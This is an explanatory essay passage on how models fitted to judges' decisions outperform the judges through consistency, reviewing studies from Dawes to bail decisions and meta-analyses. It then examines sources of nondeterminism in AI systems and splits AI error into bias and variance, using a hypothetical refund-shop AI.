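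If the Illinois students' departures from their own linear policies had no predictive value, the ratio of 0.33 to 0.50 implies an R_s of about 0.66, lower than the average for Goldberg's clinicians. The students had no practice in making these predictions, so it would not be surprising if they were less consistent.

The judges in these experiments knew that nothing depended on their answers. In 1971 Dawes published a test on real decisions made by his own admissions committee in Oregon's psychology department. The students had entered between 1964 and 1967. In the spring of 1969, faculty members rated those they knew on a five-point scale, from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding", and the criterion was each student's average rating. The model used three cues: the score on the Graduate Record Examination (a standard admissions test), undergraduate grades, and how selective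 the student's college was.

The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, and a linear model of the committee had a correlation of 0.25. Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013), an investment firm's summary of the study, reports a correlation of 0.21 for undergraduate grades alone. The committee was therefore slightly less accurate than grades alone, although it had read letters and transcripts.

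Those figures are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. The study included 111 students, but the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could compute the committee's validity for only 23 of them. With 23 students, an observed correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The difference of 0.06 between model and committee is very small compared with that range.

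Selection also makes the committee look worse than it was. Faculty members could rate only students whom the committee had admitted, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. If the committee was excellent at spotting hopeless applicants and rejected them all, the data would not reflect that skill. The committee's ratings of the admitted students also fall in a narrow range near the top, which lowers their correlation with the faculty's ratings.

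### Factory managers

Bowman's *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* applied the method to production and staffing. A typical rule of his kind sets next month's production as a weighted sum of the current workforce, warehouse stock and the sales forecast, with weights from a regression on the managers' past decisions. In *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, Remus (1974) says that Bowman's theory treats a manager as someone who estimates the coefficients of a linear rule.

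Bowman illustrated the method with half a dozen test cases. Armstrong's tally of three improvements in four companies is too small to give a success rate. But the managers' results still matter because a company can measure them in money, and that measure includes the effect of constant bias, which a correlation misses.

Part of Bowman's explanation is that the cost curve is nearly flat around the best decision, so occasional large errors cost a manager more than consistent small ones. Suppose that missing the best production level by d units costs an amount proportional to d². A manager who is too high by b units on average, with random variation of standard deviation s, then has an average cost proportional to b² + s². If b = 10 and s = 30, that is 100 + 900, so a rule that copies the bias but removes the variation cuts the cost of error by 90%. If b = 30 and s = 10, the rule cuts it by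 only 10%.

Kunreuther's *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* compared rules of this type with the actual plans of an electronics firm. The rule did best on the initial production estimates, when the manager had the least information about future sales. For these estimates, a plan based on his average past behaviour performed considerably better than his own, as we would expect from the algebra. A manager with no special information about the coming month has no good reason to depart from his usual rule, so his departures are likely to be noise.

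*Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment* examined the question in a business game with competing players. Linear rules fitted the players' decisions well. A player's rank in the game was related to both how erratic and how biased their decisions were, so smoothing out the erratic decisions would have addressed only one of the two problems.

### Random weights

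In 1971 Dawes explained these results by saying that decision makers apply valid principles poorly and that a model extracts those principles. In 1972 he said he had been wrong about this explanation.

The doubt that had been bothering him was whether any linear model would have done as well. To find out, Dawes had a research assistant build models with random weights. The assistant first scaled every cue so that a higher value should mean a better outcome (or a likelier diagnosis). He then drew a number from a bell curve for each cue, dropped any minus sign, and used the result as the weight. He did this 10,000 times for each task. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974, and Dawes gives these average validities:

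| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

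Random weights beat the models of the judges in three of the five tasks, and equal weights beat those models in all five. In the faculty ratings, equal weights did nearly twice as well as the model of the committee.

The last row comes from a laboratory experiment by Yntema and Torgerson. People learned to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and shade, and they saw the right answer after every attempt. The true formula multiplied the features together in pairs, but a linear model of a person's estimates still beat that person. Dawes lists 0.84 as an average across judges, while Goldberg describes the same pair of figures, 0.84 and 0.89, as the results of one subject. This is the only task with immediate feedback and the only one where the judge's weights clearly beat random ones. That hints that feedback teaches people useful weights, but the evidence is a single task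 and perhaps a single person.

It is no accident that equal weights beat random ones throughout. Take M cues, all on the same scale, which correlate with the criterion at r₁, r₂ and so on, and with one another at r̄ on average. Their plain sum has a validity of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √[M + M(M − 1) r̄]

Since r̄ can't exceed 1, the denominator can't exceed M, and the sum is always at least as valid as the average cue. If two cues each have a validity of 0.40 and correlate at 0.30, their sum has a validity of 0.50. The same argument works if each "cue" is the output of a random-weight model. Thousands of such models average out to equal weights, so equal weights must do better than the typical random model.

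Even a badly wrong weight reduces accuracy only slightly. Dawes illustrates this with a single cue whose true correlation with the criterion is 0.71. The best prediction has a mean squared error of 0.50. Misjudging the correlation as 1.01 or 0.41, a gross mistake either way, raises the error only to about 0.59. Psychologists call this a "flat maximum" because accuracy hardly changes across a wide range of weights around the best ones.

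How flat the maximum is depends on how the cues correlate, though. The correlation of 0.80 between X + 2Y and 2X + Y holds for uncorrelated cues. If X and Y correlate at ρ, it becomes (4 + 5ρ)/(5 + 4ρ), which is 0.93 when ρ is 0.5 but only 0.50 when ρ is −0.5. Test scores and grades tend to rise together, so the choice of weights barely affects which students rank highest. The weights matter much more when cues are negatively correlated, as low price and high quality might be in a purchasing decision.

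*The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* quotes Dawes recalling that many people refused to believe the finding until they tried random weights on their own data, and that others then showed it was trivial. Dawes agreed, and added that he was lucky not to have known this at the time.

### Consistency measured separately

A model with random weights differs from an expert in two ways. Its weights are arbitrary, and it applies them identically to everyone. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, separated the effects of these differences using data on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates rated each candidate on seven dimensions, including leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. The criterion was how supervisors later rated the candidates' work.

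The researchers built two kinds of random model. The consistent kind used the same seven random weights, each between 0 and 0.5, for every candidate, while the inconsistent kind used seven new weights for each candidate. The researchers ran each kind 10,000 times per sample.

| | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 231 | 195 | 421 |
| Experts' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
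| Random weights, new for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, same for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Runs in which consistent random weights beat the experts | 77% | 100% | 100% |

Using the same arbitrary weights for every candidate, instead of new ones for each, doubled or nearly doubled validity in all three samples. At Company B, the experts did about as well as weights that changed randomly with each candidate.

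Some of these figures are inconsistent. In Company B's first sample, random weights average 0.34 and equal weights 0.33, yet Yu and Kuncel report that random weights did better in only 33% of the runs. At Company A, inconsistent weights reached 0.19 in some runs but reportedly never beat the experts' 0.17. The treatment of missing data might explain this, since the results pool five versions of each dataset, but rounding can't. The gap at Company B is too wide for such discrepancies to change the conclusion. At Company A the experts trail by only 0.01, so it would be safer to call the result a tie.

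The study also pools ratings from many assessors and treats them as one expert's. Each company had between 23 and 30 assessors, and none of them saw enough candidates to be analyzed separately. If one assessor cared mostly about leadership and another mostly about judgment, each could have been consistent while the pooled ratings looked inconsistent. A company that uses one AI for every case wouldn't have this problem, so it has less to gain from consistency than these results suggest.

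### What the expert still contributes

The models with random weights still relied on human knowledge, because someone had chosen the cues and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. If the signs had been random too, half of the models would have ranked people backwards. So even though arbitrary weights do as well as the expert's, fitting a model to an expert isn't necessarily pointless.

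That knowledge came from people, and Dawes thinks it is where their expertise lies. He cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived. A regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival, so they had identified useful information but combined it poorly.

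A model fitted to past decisions can recover the signs of the weights when nobody is sure of them. In admissions, everyone knows that higher grades are better, but in the refund shop, many earlier refunds could indicate fraud or just a loyal customer who buys a lot. The AI's thousands of decisions at least show whether it counts earlier refunds for or against a customer. The shop can fit the model, read off the signs and check them with somebody who knows the business, since the model would copy any sign the AI had reversed. If equal weights then do better than the fitted ones, as they did in all five of Dawes's tasks, the shop has no further use for the fitted weights in replacing the AI's decisions.

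### Loan officers and skewed cues

By 1979, Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. Robert Libby (1976) gave 43 loan officers, 16 from small banks in Illinois and 27 from large ones in Philadelphia, the accounts of 60 companies. Half of the companies had gone bankrupt within three years, and the officers had to say which. They worked from five financial ratios they had requested.

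On average, the officers classified 44.4 companies correctly (74%), and the models of the officers classified 43.3 correctly (72%). Libby found that 33 of the 43 officers (77%) beat their models, and he concluded that bootstrapping had failed. Dawes suggests this may be because the officers were highly skilled experts predicting a highly reliable criterion.

Lewis Goldberg reanalysed the data the same year and reversed the result. Several of the ratios had very skewed distributions, with most companies bunched together and a few far from the rest. He rescaled the ratios to a roughly normal shape and refitted the models to the same judgments. This time 31 of the 43 models (72%) beat their officers.

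An invented example shows how skew can do this. Five companies have assets worth 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 16 times their debts. A loan officer adds one point to her safety score each time this ratio doubles, so she scores the companies −1, 0, 1, 2 and 4, with no noise. A straight line fitted to her scores correlates with them at 0.91, which looks excellent. But the company at 16 dominates the fit and makes the line shallow. The officer puts two full points between the companies at 0.5 and 2, while the fitted line puts only 0.41 points between them. That difference matters most for predicting bankruptcy, and it would nearly disappear in a model with four other ratios. If the analyst takes the logarithm of the ratio first, the line reproduces her scores exactly.

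So Libby's officers may have won only because the models were poor copies of them. In the lens model, the skew lowered R_s and raised C, because part of the officers' sound, systematic judgment ended up in the residuals. Goldberg's correction is legitimate in that it uses only the cues, not information about which companies failed. But he made it after seeing the models lose, and an analyst who tries enough transformations can usually find one that produces the result they prefer. A better procedure is to choose the scaling before looking at any outcomes, by testing which one best predicts the officers' decisions on companies left out of the fit. The refund shop should choose the scaling for its prices, which might run from $5 to $3,000, in the same way.

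The dispute was over a difference of about one company in 60, with Libby's officers ahead of the models of their judgments. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone did better than either group, classifying 48 of the 60 companies correctly. Dawes points out that only nine of the 43 officers did better than that.

### Judges deciding on bail

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec and colleagues (2018) made the comparison on a far larger set of real decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They had records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City whom a judge had either released or held before trial. Under state law, the judge is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant won't return to court.

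Most of the paper, including its well-known figures, concerns an algorithm that the researchers trained on outcomes. In their simulations, it could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The researchers also trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' own release decisions. When they tested what would happen if this "predicted judge" made the decisions, it did better than the real judges. They concluded that whatever made judges depart from their predicted decisions, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly added noise rather than useful private information.

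This is bootstrapping on a modern scale, with two differences. First, the predicted judge was a flexible machine-learning model trained on many cases, so a model doesn't have to be a weighted sum of a few cues to smooth out noise. Second, it learned from many judges at once. Like Goldberg's model of the composite, it removed differences between people as well as each person's lapses, so the result doesn't show how much a model of one judge would improve on that judge.

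Scoring the predicted judge was difficult because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so outcomes are known only for the people whom judges released. If the model recommends releasing someone whom the judge held, nobody can check whether it was right. The held defendants are also not a random sample, because the judge saw each one in person and may have held him for a good reason that isn't in the file.

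The researchers dealt with this by using the model only to hold defendants whom judges had released. Courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those fail to appear. Stricter judges release 80, and 14 fail to appear. The model then chooses ten of the lenient judges' 90 to hold. Because all 90 were actually released, their outcomes are on record. If six of those ten failed to appear, the model's 80 releases include 12 failures, compared with 14 among the strict judges' 80.

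The method can't show whether the defendants whom even lenient judges detained would have come back to court. It also assumes that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at using information that isn't in the file.

The refund shop also rarely learns whether a refusal was correct, but it can find out more directly. It could approve a small random share of the requests that the AI refuses, inspect the returned items, and use those cases to score both the AI and the fitted model. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random to improve its statistics, but the shop would risk only a few undeserved refunds.

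## Pooled results and a preregistered experiment

Most of the early studies favoured the models, but several were small, and the conclusion about the loan officers changed when Goldberg rescaled the cues. Reviews that pool many studies give a more stable estimate of how often the model outperforms the judge and by how much. They also help explain why the gain was 0.17 for one group of students and close to zero for some other judges.

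### Eleven comparisons

Armstrong looked for every published study that compared experts' forecasts with those of models fitted to the same experts. He found eleven. The models were more accurate in eight, the experts were more accurate in one, and two were ties.

Armstrong rated six of the eight gains as large, but he used no fixed scale, and some of the ratings are generous. In one of the six, thirteen managers forecast how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell in a year, and models of the managers reduced the average error by 6.4%. Another is Goldberg's reanalysis of the loan officers, for which Kaufmann and Wittmann put the models' average lead at only 0.03. The review is therefore better evidence that models usually outperform the people they are based on than that they do so by a large margin.

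The experts outperformed their models in only one study, which was by far the largest. In the Israeli army, 116 interviewers rated 26,197 conscripts on their chances of success, and the criterion was whether a conscript later deserted, went to prison or otherwise broke discipline. The interviewers' ratings had a validity of 0.230 and the models' predictions 0.216. Armstrong points out that the interviewers favoured independent-minded conscripts, although there is no reason to expect independence to keep a soldier out of trouble. The models applied the same preference to every conscript.

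He recommends a fitted model over unaided judgment when four conditions hold. The problem should be complex enough that people apply their own rules unevenly, but not so complex that nobody can structure it. The analyst should be able to estimate the weights reliably, and can check this by having the expert judge the same cases a week later and fitting a second model. The expert's rules should have some validity. Finally, the judgment that the model replaces should be that of unskilled individuals, since skilled experts and well-run groups are less inconsistent.

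Armstrong gives journal reviewers' bias against surprising findings as an example of a rule without validity. A reviewer who applied this bias with perfect consistency would reject every paper with a surprising result, so such papers have a better chance with an inconsistent reviewer.

### What the size of the gain depends on

Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 tasks from 78 papers, with nearly 320,000 judgments in all, on matters as different as hailstorms and violence among prison inmates. (Those are the counts in their 2007 working paper, which also supplies the averages below. The version that Karelaia and Hogarth published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.)

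On average, G was 0.81, R_e was 0.79, R_s was 0.80 and C was 0.05. The judges' validity averaged 0.55 and the models' 0.64, a lead of 0.09. That is three times the lead in Goldberg's study of clinicians, and the breakdown by type of task suggests why:

| Type of task | Tasks | C | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice judges | 200 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Judges with some training | 29 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
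| Expert judges | 27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Researchers supply the cue values | 211 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Judges find or infer the cues | 40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Uncorrelated cues | 106 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Highly correlated cues | 25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Laboratory | 208 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Field | 48 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The model is ahead in every row, but its lead is small wherever C is large. Experts were only slightly more consistent than novices, with an R_s of 0.83 compared with 0.79, so consistency can't explain why models of experts gained so little. By the lens model equation, a model of the average expert gains about 0.09 from consistency but loses about 0.06 because it misses some of the expert's knowledge, while a model of the average novice loses almost nothing this way.

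Karelaia and Hogarth also ran regressions to separate these influences. The lead was larger when the criterion was predictable and the judge inconsistent, which partly follows from the formula for the gain, since it includes both R_e and R_s. After they allowed for this, supplying the cue values still increased the lead and expertise still reduced it. The opportunity to learn also reduced it, although the unadjusted average was higher with learning (0.10) than without (0.07), probably because the learning tasks were more predictable.

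The refund shop's AI has to find its own cues, and a capable AI may be more like the experts than the novices. For both reasons, the shop should expect a smaller lead than average.

Even the average may overstate the models' advantage. In many laboratory tasks, the researcher generates the right answers from a formula plus random error, so a judge can't know anything useful beyond the cues. Where an experimental paper gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. They also calculated the models' validity from regressions on the same cases that the judges had rated, and they acknowledge that only a test on new cases would settle how valid the models are. Goldberg's models lost some of their advantage over the judges when tested on new cases.

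Across tasks, G and R_s correlated at 0.42, so where judges were inconsistent, they also tended to weight the cues badly. A model that removes a lot of noise will therefore often copy a fairly poor policy.

### Expertise, domain and the choice of criterion

Kaufmann and Wittmann analyzed only tasks without feedback. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann had argued in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) that people in ordinary work rarely learn whether they were right. For example, a doctor may never see a patient again.

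The 2016 analysis covers 35 studies, 52 tasks and 1,110 fitted models. The models' average lead was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. Kaufmann and Wittmann report that the models won in 42 of the 52 tasks, but their list of results has 35 gains, 11 losses and six ties. Counting the ties as wins would bring the total to 41.

These reviews share many studies, so they aren't independent confirmations of one another. They also sometimes differ on a study's result. Armstrong describes the life insurance study as a small gain for the models, while Kaufmann and Wittmann record it as a loss of 0.08.

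Kaufmann and Wittmann then corrected for "artifacts", features of a study's design that distort its correlations. If supervisors' ratings are an erratic measure of job performance, even a perfect prediction of performance will correlate imperfectly with them. Reducing a continuous outcome to yes or no also lowers correlations. In the 44 tasks with enough information, the corrections raised the average lead from 0.07 to 0.23. Kaufmann and Wittmann consider the higher figure more accurate.

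The uncorrected lead of 0.07 is a safer estimate than the corrected 0.23. The standard correction for an unreliable criterion divides a correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability. Because the judge and the model are both scored against the same criterion, the correction enlarges both validities and the gap between them by the same factor. To turn 0.07 into 0.23, the reliability would have to be about 0.09, which would mean that two measurements of the same outcome barely agreed. Most of the increase must come from another part of the calculation, which corrects the components of the lens model equation separately and then recombines them. The overall corrected lead is also higher than the corrected leads for both experts (0.22) and novices (0.17).

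The effect of expertise evidently depends on which tasks are included and how the analyst combines them. In the full set of tasks, the models' lead was 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices, much as Karelaia and Hogarth had found. After the corrections for artifacts, the lead was larger for experts, but in the smaller set it was already larger for them before any correction, by 0.13 to 0.02. Kaufmann and Wittmann conclude that there is no clear evidence either way. They know of only one study that gave experts and novices the same tasks. It had two weather experts and two students, and the models' lead was zero on all four tasks.

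They also found no clear differences between professions. The average lead was 0.00 in medicine, 0.02 in business, 0.11 in education and 0.14 in psychology, but the margins of error overlap. The psychology figure depends heavily on eight students who predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale. The models of these students are listed as 0.73 ahead in one task and 0.67 ahead in another. In the first task, the students' validity was 0.23, so the model's would have to be 0.96, which is hard to believe for a prediction from an interview. Camerer had recorded a lead of 0.08 for the same study. Without those two tasks, the lead in psychology drops to about 0.04 and the overall average to 0.06.

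The models' lead was largest, at 0.08, when the criterion was objective, such as an actual bankruptcy or temperature. It was 0.07 when the criterion was a test score and 0.03 when it was somebody's opinion. Only four tasks used opinions, so the difference may be due to chance, but opinions could plausibly favour the human judge. If one doctor's judgments are scored against another's, the two may share hunches, right or wrong, that no weighted sum of the cues can express. A company that scored its AI against another AI's verdicts could underrate the fitted model for the same reason.

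### Guessing the temperature in Sydney

Many of the pooled studies are decades old, and the researchers could choose an analysis after seeing the data. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) registered their analyses in advance and recruited 1,440 Americans online. Each participant forecast the average daily high for every month of the year in three cities, one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. The researchers call these environments "kind", "challenging" and "wicked", respectively. They gave participants no feedback and compared the forecasts with weather records from 1980 to 2020.

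Half of the participants worked unaided. Before each set of forecasts, the others could pick one of 18 large American cities and see a smooth temperature curve modeled from its records. Someone forecasting for Sacramento might choose Los Angeles and adjust from there. This help reduced the average error from 16.1°F to 12.7°F.

Hardy and colleagues then fitted a separate curve to each participant's twelve forecasts for each city, 4,320 curves in all, with the month as the only cue. Each curve was a polynomial that could bend a few times over the year, with a penalty that limited how closely it followed jumps in the forecasts. Replacing the forecasts with the curve reduced the average error by another 0.63 degrees for participants who had help and by 0.75 for those who did not, or about 5% in both groups. Showing people a relevant model had improved their forecasts about five times as much.

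The two methods helped in different places. These are average errors in degrees Fahrenheit, with the last row worked out from the total reductions that Hardy and colleagues report:

| | United States | Other northern cities | Southern cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided forecasts | 14.5 | 15.9 | 17.9 |
| Forecasts with the American model | 9.7 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Curves fitted to those forecasts | 9.8 | 11.8 | 14.6 |

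The fitted curves didn't reduce error for American cities, but they reduced it by about 0.7 degrees for other northern cities and 1.3 for southern ones. One likely reason is that people guess more erratically about places they know little about. A participant might put Luanda at 85 degrees in March, 70 in April and 88 in May, and a smooth curve would remove the dip. For American cities, participants could copy a smooth, nearly correct curve on the screen, so their guesses had fewer erratic errors to remove.

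But some of the errors for southern cities were consistent. People who forget that the seasons are reversed make the same mistake all year, and a model that copies their forecasts should copy the mistake too. Many participants probably did forget. On average, their adjustments to the American curve hardly changed the error for southern cities, whereas adjustments by the 10% who knew the most about weather reduced it greatly.

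Smoothing can reduce even this systematic error, by accident. In a city in the southern hemisphere, the average high might vary smoothly between 80 degrees in January and 60 in July. A participant with the seasons backwards forecasts 60 for January and 80 for July, and is 20 degrees out both times. Replacing each forecast with the average of the forecasts for the months before and after changes January to about 61 and July to about 79, because the neighboring months are less extreme. Both errors fall to about 19 degrees because the curve is flatter, though the seasons are still backwards. If the forecasts had been right, the same flattening would have added an error of about one degree.

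Hardy and colleagues tried this averaging of neighbouring months, and it worked about as well as the polynomial, whose penalty also favours flatter curves. Part of the gain in the southern hemisphere may therefore come from flattening the curves rather than removing noise. Comparing participants who had the seasons right with those who had them backwards would separate the two effects. Either way, most of the systematic error remained, since the fitted curves for southern cities were still off by 14.6 degrees, about as much as unaided guesses for American cities.

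The averaging estimates each month without using the participant's forecast for that month, and its estimates were still more accurate overall than the forecasts they replaced. The refund shop could check its AI in a similar way, without running a regression, by comparing each decision with the AI's decisions on the most similar requests.

### How far to trust a departure

Pooled studies can include only tasks whose cues someone has turned into numbers. Most of Kaufmann and Wittmann's judges worked from written profiles and never met the patient or applicant. Tasks such as repairing a computer program or answering an open question have no obvious list of cues, so we can't use an average lead of 0.07 or 0.09 to predict how well a fitted model would do on them.

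An average also doesn't show how the gain is spread across forecasts. For unaided participants in the temperature experiment, a gain of 0.75 degrees per forecast adds up to 9 degrees over the twelve months. That total could come from correcting one forecast by 9 degrees or all twelve by 0.75 degrees each. The curve would be an equally good replacement for the participant's forecasts in either case, but it would help flag errors only in the first, where one forecast stands out.

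Karelaia and Hogarth's averages do allow a rough estimate of how much a departure from the fitted model is worth. With judgments and outcomes both in standard deviations, the share of a departure that shows up in the outcome is

C × √(1 − R_e²) / √(1 − R_s²)

Across all the tasks, when a judgment is one standard deviation above what the judge's own model predicts, the outcome is on average only 0.05 standard deviations above what the best linear formula predicts. For experts, the figure is about 0.20. A typical departure from the model is therefore nearly all error, and an expert's is about four-fifths error.

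That is encouraging for anyone who wants to flag departures, but it is an average over all kinds of departure. The share would also be 0.05 if nineteen departures in twenty were worthless and the twentieth was a broken leg that the judge had read perfectly. A reviewer would need to treat that one very differently but couldn't identify it from C.

A direct test would sort the decisions by their distance from the fitted model and count the errors among the most distant. The *Time* magazine study comes closest, because it compared the largest errors as well as the average ones. The models' largest errors were still 80% as large as the managers', but the difference means that some of the managers' worst forecasts must have departed from their own usual rules. The comparison leaves out departures that were right, which a monitor would also have flagged.

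## How much of an AI's error is inconsistency

Models of human judges gained accuracy because the judges were inconsistent. An AI may be much more or much less consistent than a person, so the possible gain depends on how noisy its decisions are. Resampling an AI measures this noise more cleanly than asking people to repeat their judgments, because an AI doesn't remember its earlier answers unless someone shows them to it.

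### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and normally uses those probabilities to draw the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which is what people usually mean by switching sampling off.

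A single random draw can matter a lot in an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to take actions. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and pass cases to a person. Given the same message, it may ask a question in one run, check the account in another and recommend escalation in a third. Each action changes what the agent reads next, so the runs become more different as they continue. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, can make the draws repeatable, but the runs may still differ if the order database changes between them.

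Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws but leaves small numerical differences between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰, which comes to 0 if the computer does the addition first and 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition, so the answer to a question can depend on how busy the service is.

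*The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the lab's work, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. With software that keeps the order of addition constant, all 1,000 were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this caused an average slowdown of 34% with LMSYS's software and 61.5% with the lab's.

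Rounding changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it ran alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% where the top two scores were closest. But one changed token can change everything after it. If each token has an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 365-token answer has an even chance of containing at least one change. In the paper's test on school maths problems, 54% of the written answers differed between the two conditions, though two different texts can still reach the same result.

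Even when an AI's computation is perfectly repeatable, its answers can still change with the wording, as the two kettle messages illustrated. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports tests in which researchers added things like social-media fillers to the text that AI judges read. With sampling off, the judge based on Llama changed its verdict about 12% of the time. The GPT judge did so about 2% of the time for each single type of alteration.

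The order of the material may matter too. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge read 20 answers to one question and sorted them into incompatible positions. When the researchers shuffled the answers and repeated the test, the judge reached the same conclusion about whether there was one position or several 92% of the time. The other 8% combines the effects of order and sampling.

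In long tasks, all these differences have more chances to affect the outcome. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop computer tasks. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only 36%, so on about 42% of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

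With sampling off and the order of addition fixed, one of three smaller agents completed 18.0% of tasks in all three runs, up from 12.5%. Another rose from 15.2% to 20.5%, but the third fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. The first agent was still not fully repeatable. It succeeded in 25.9% of its runs but completed only 18.0% of tasks in all three, and these percentages would be equal if every run of a task had the same result. Screens and software can respond differently from run to run, and cosmetic changes to the screen alone lowered the reliability of an agent based on Claude.

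Unclear instructions also caused some of the inconsistency. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of its earlier failures may have come from reasonable readings of a vague request.

| Source of variation | Does switching off sampling remove it? | What else reduces it |
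|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes | Averaging repeated answers |
| Rounding | No | A fixed order of addition, or more precise arithmetic |
| Wording and order of the prompt | No | Averaging over different versions |
| Changes in the agent's surroundings | No | Replaying recorded results |
| Unclear instructions | No | Clearer instructions |

When an AI reasons before it answers, switching off sampling doesn't necessarily produce its most common answer. Suppose the refund AI can begin its reasoning in three ways. The most likely, with a probability of 0.4, leads it to refuse, and the other two, with probabilities of 0.3 each, lead it to approve. With sampling on, it approves 60% of the time. With sampling off (temperature zero), it always takes the most likely first step, so it consistently refuses, even though approving was its more common answer.

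*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcome (whether an agent gets the same result each time, success or failure) from consistency of trajectory (whether it takes similar steps). The refund agent could reach the same decision through five different sequences of steps. An automaton fitted to those steps would capture this variation, which a regression on the agent's final decisions would miss.

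### Splitting error into bias and variance

Measuring how often an AI changes its answer doesn't show how many of its errors are due to inconsistency. For that, an analyst needs repeated answers to questions with known correct answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, collected at least 30 answers per question and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

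Bias here is the distance between the AI's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, when the AI makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when none of the error is systematic.

For example, an AI might answer a four-option multiple-choice question 30 times, giving the correct answer, A, 18 times, B 9 times and C 3 times. One way to calculate how much of its error is inconsistency is to write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and measure squared distances.

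- **Error.** A correct answer is at a distance of 0 from the truth and a wrong one at a distance of 2, since two of its four numbers are off by 1. With 40% of the answers wrong, the average error is 0.80.
- **Bias².** The average answer is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), and the truth is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance between them is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26.
- **Variance.** The rest of the error, 0.54, is the average squared distance of the individual answers from the average answer.

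The error-incoherence is 0.54 / 0.80, or 68%. If the AI had instead given B 18 times and A 9 times, its answers would be just as scattered, but the most common one would be wrong. The variance would still be 0.54, while bias² would rise to 0.86 and the error-incoherence would fall to 39%.

Averaging several of the AI's answers reduces only the variance. If the AI averages nine answers to the first question, the variance falls from 0.54 to 0.06 and the total error from 0.80 to 0.32. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and the bias didn't change.

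A shop that needs one decision would take the most common answer instead of an average. With enough answers, the most common one is nearly always A in the first example, so the mistakes nearly disappear. In the second example it is nearly always B, so the AI's accuracy on that question falls from 30% to about zero.

Repeating the question also becomes impractical once an agent acts on its answers. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent working in the real world usually can't undo its actions and start again. For example, an agent can average nine draft refund decisions, but not nine refunds it has already sent.

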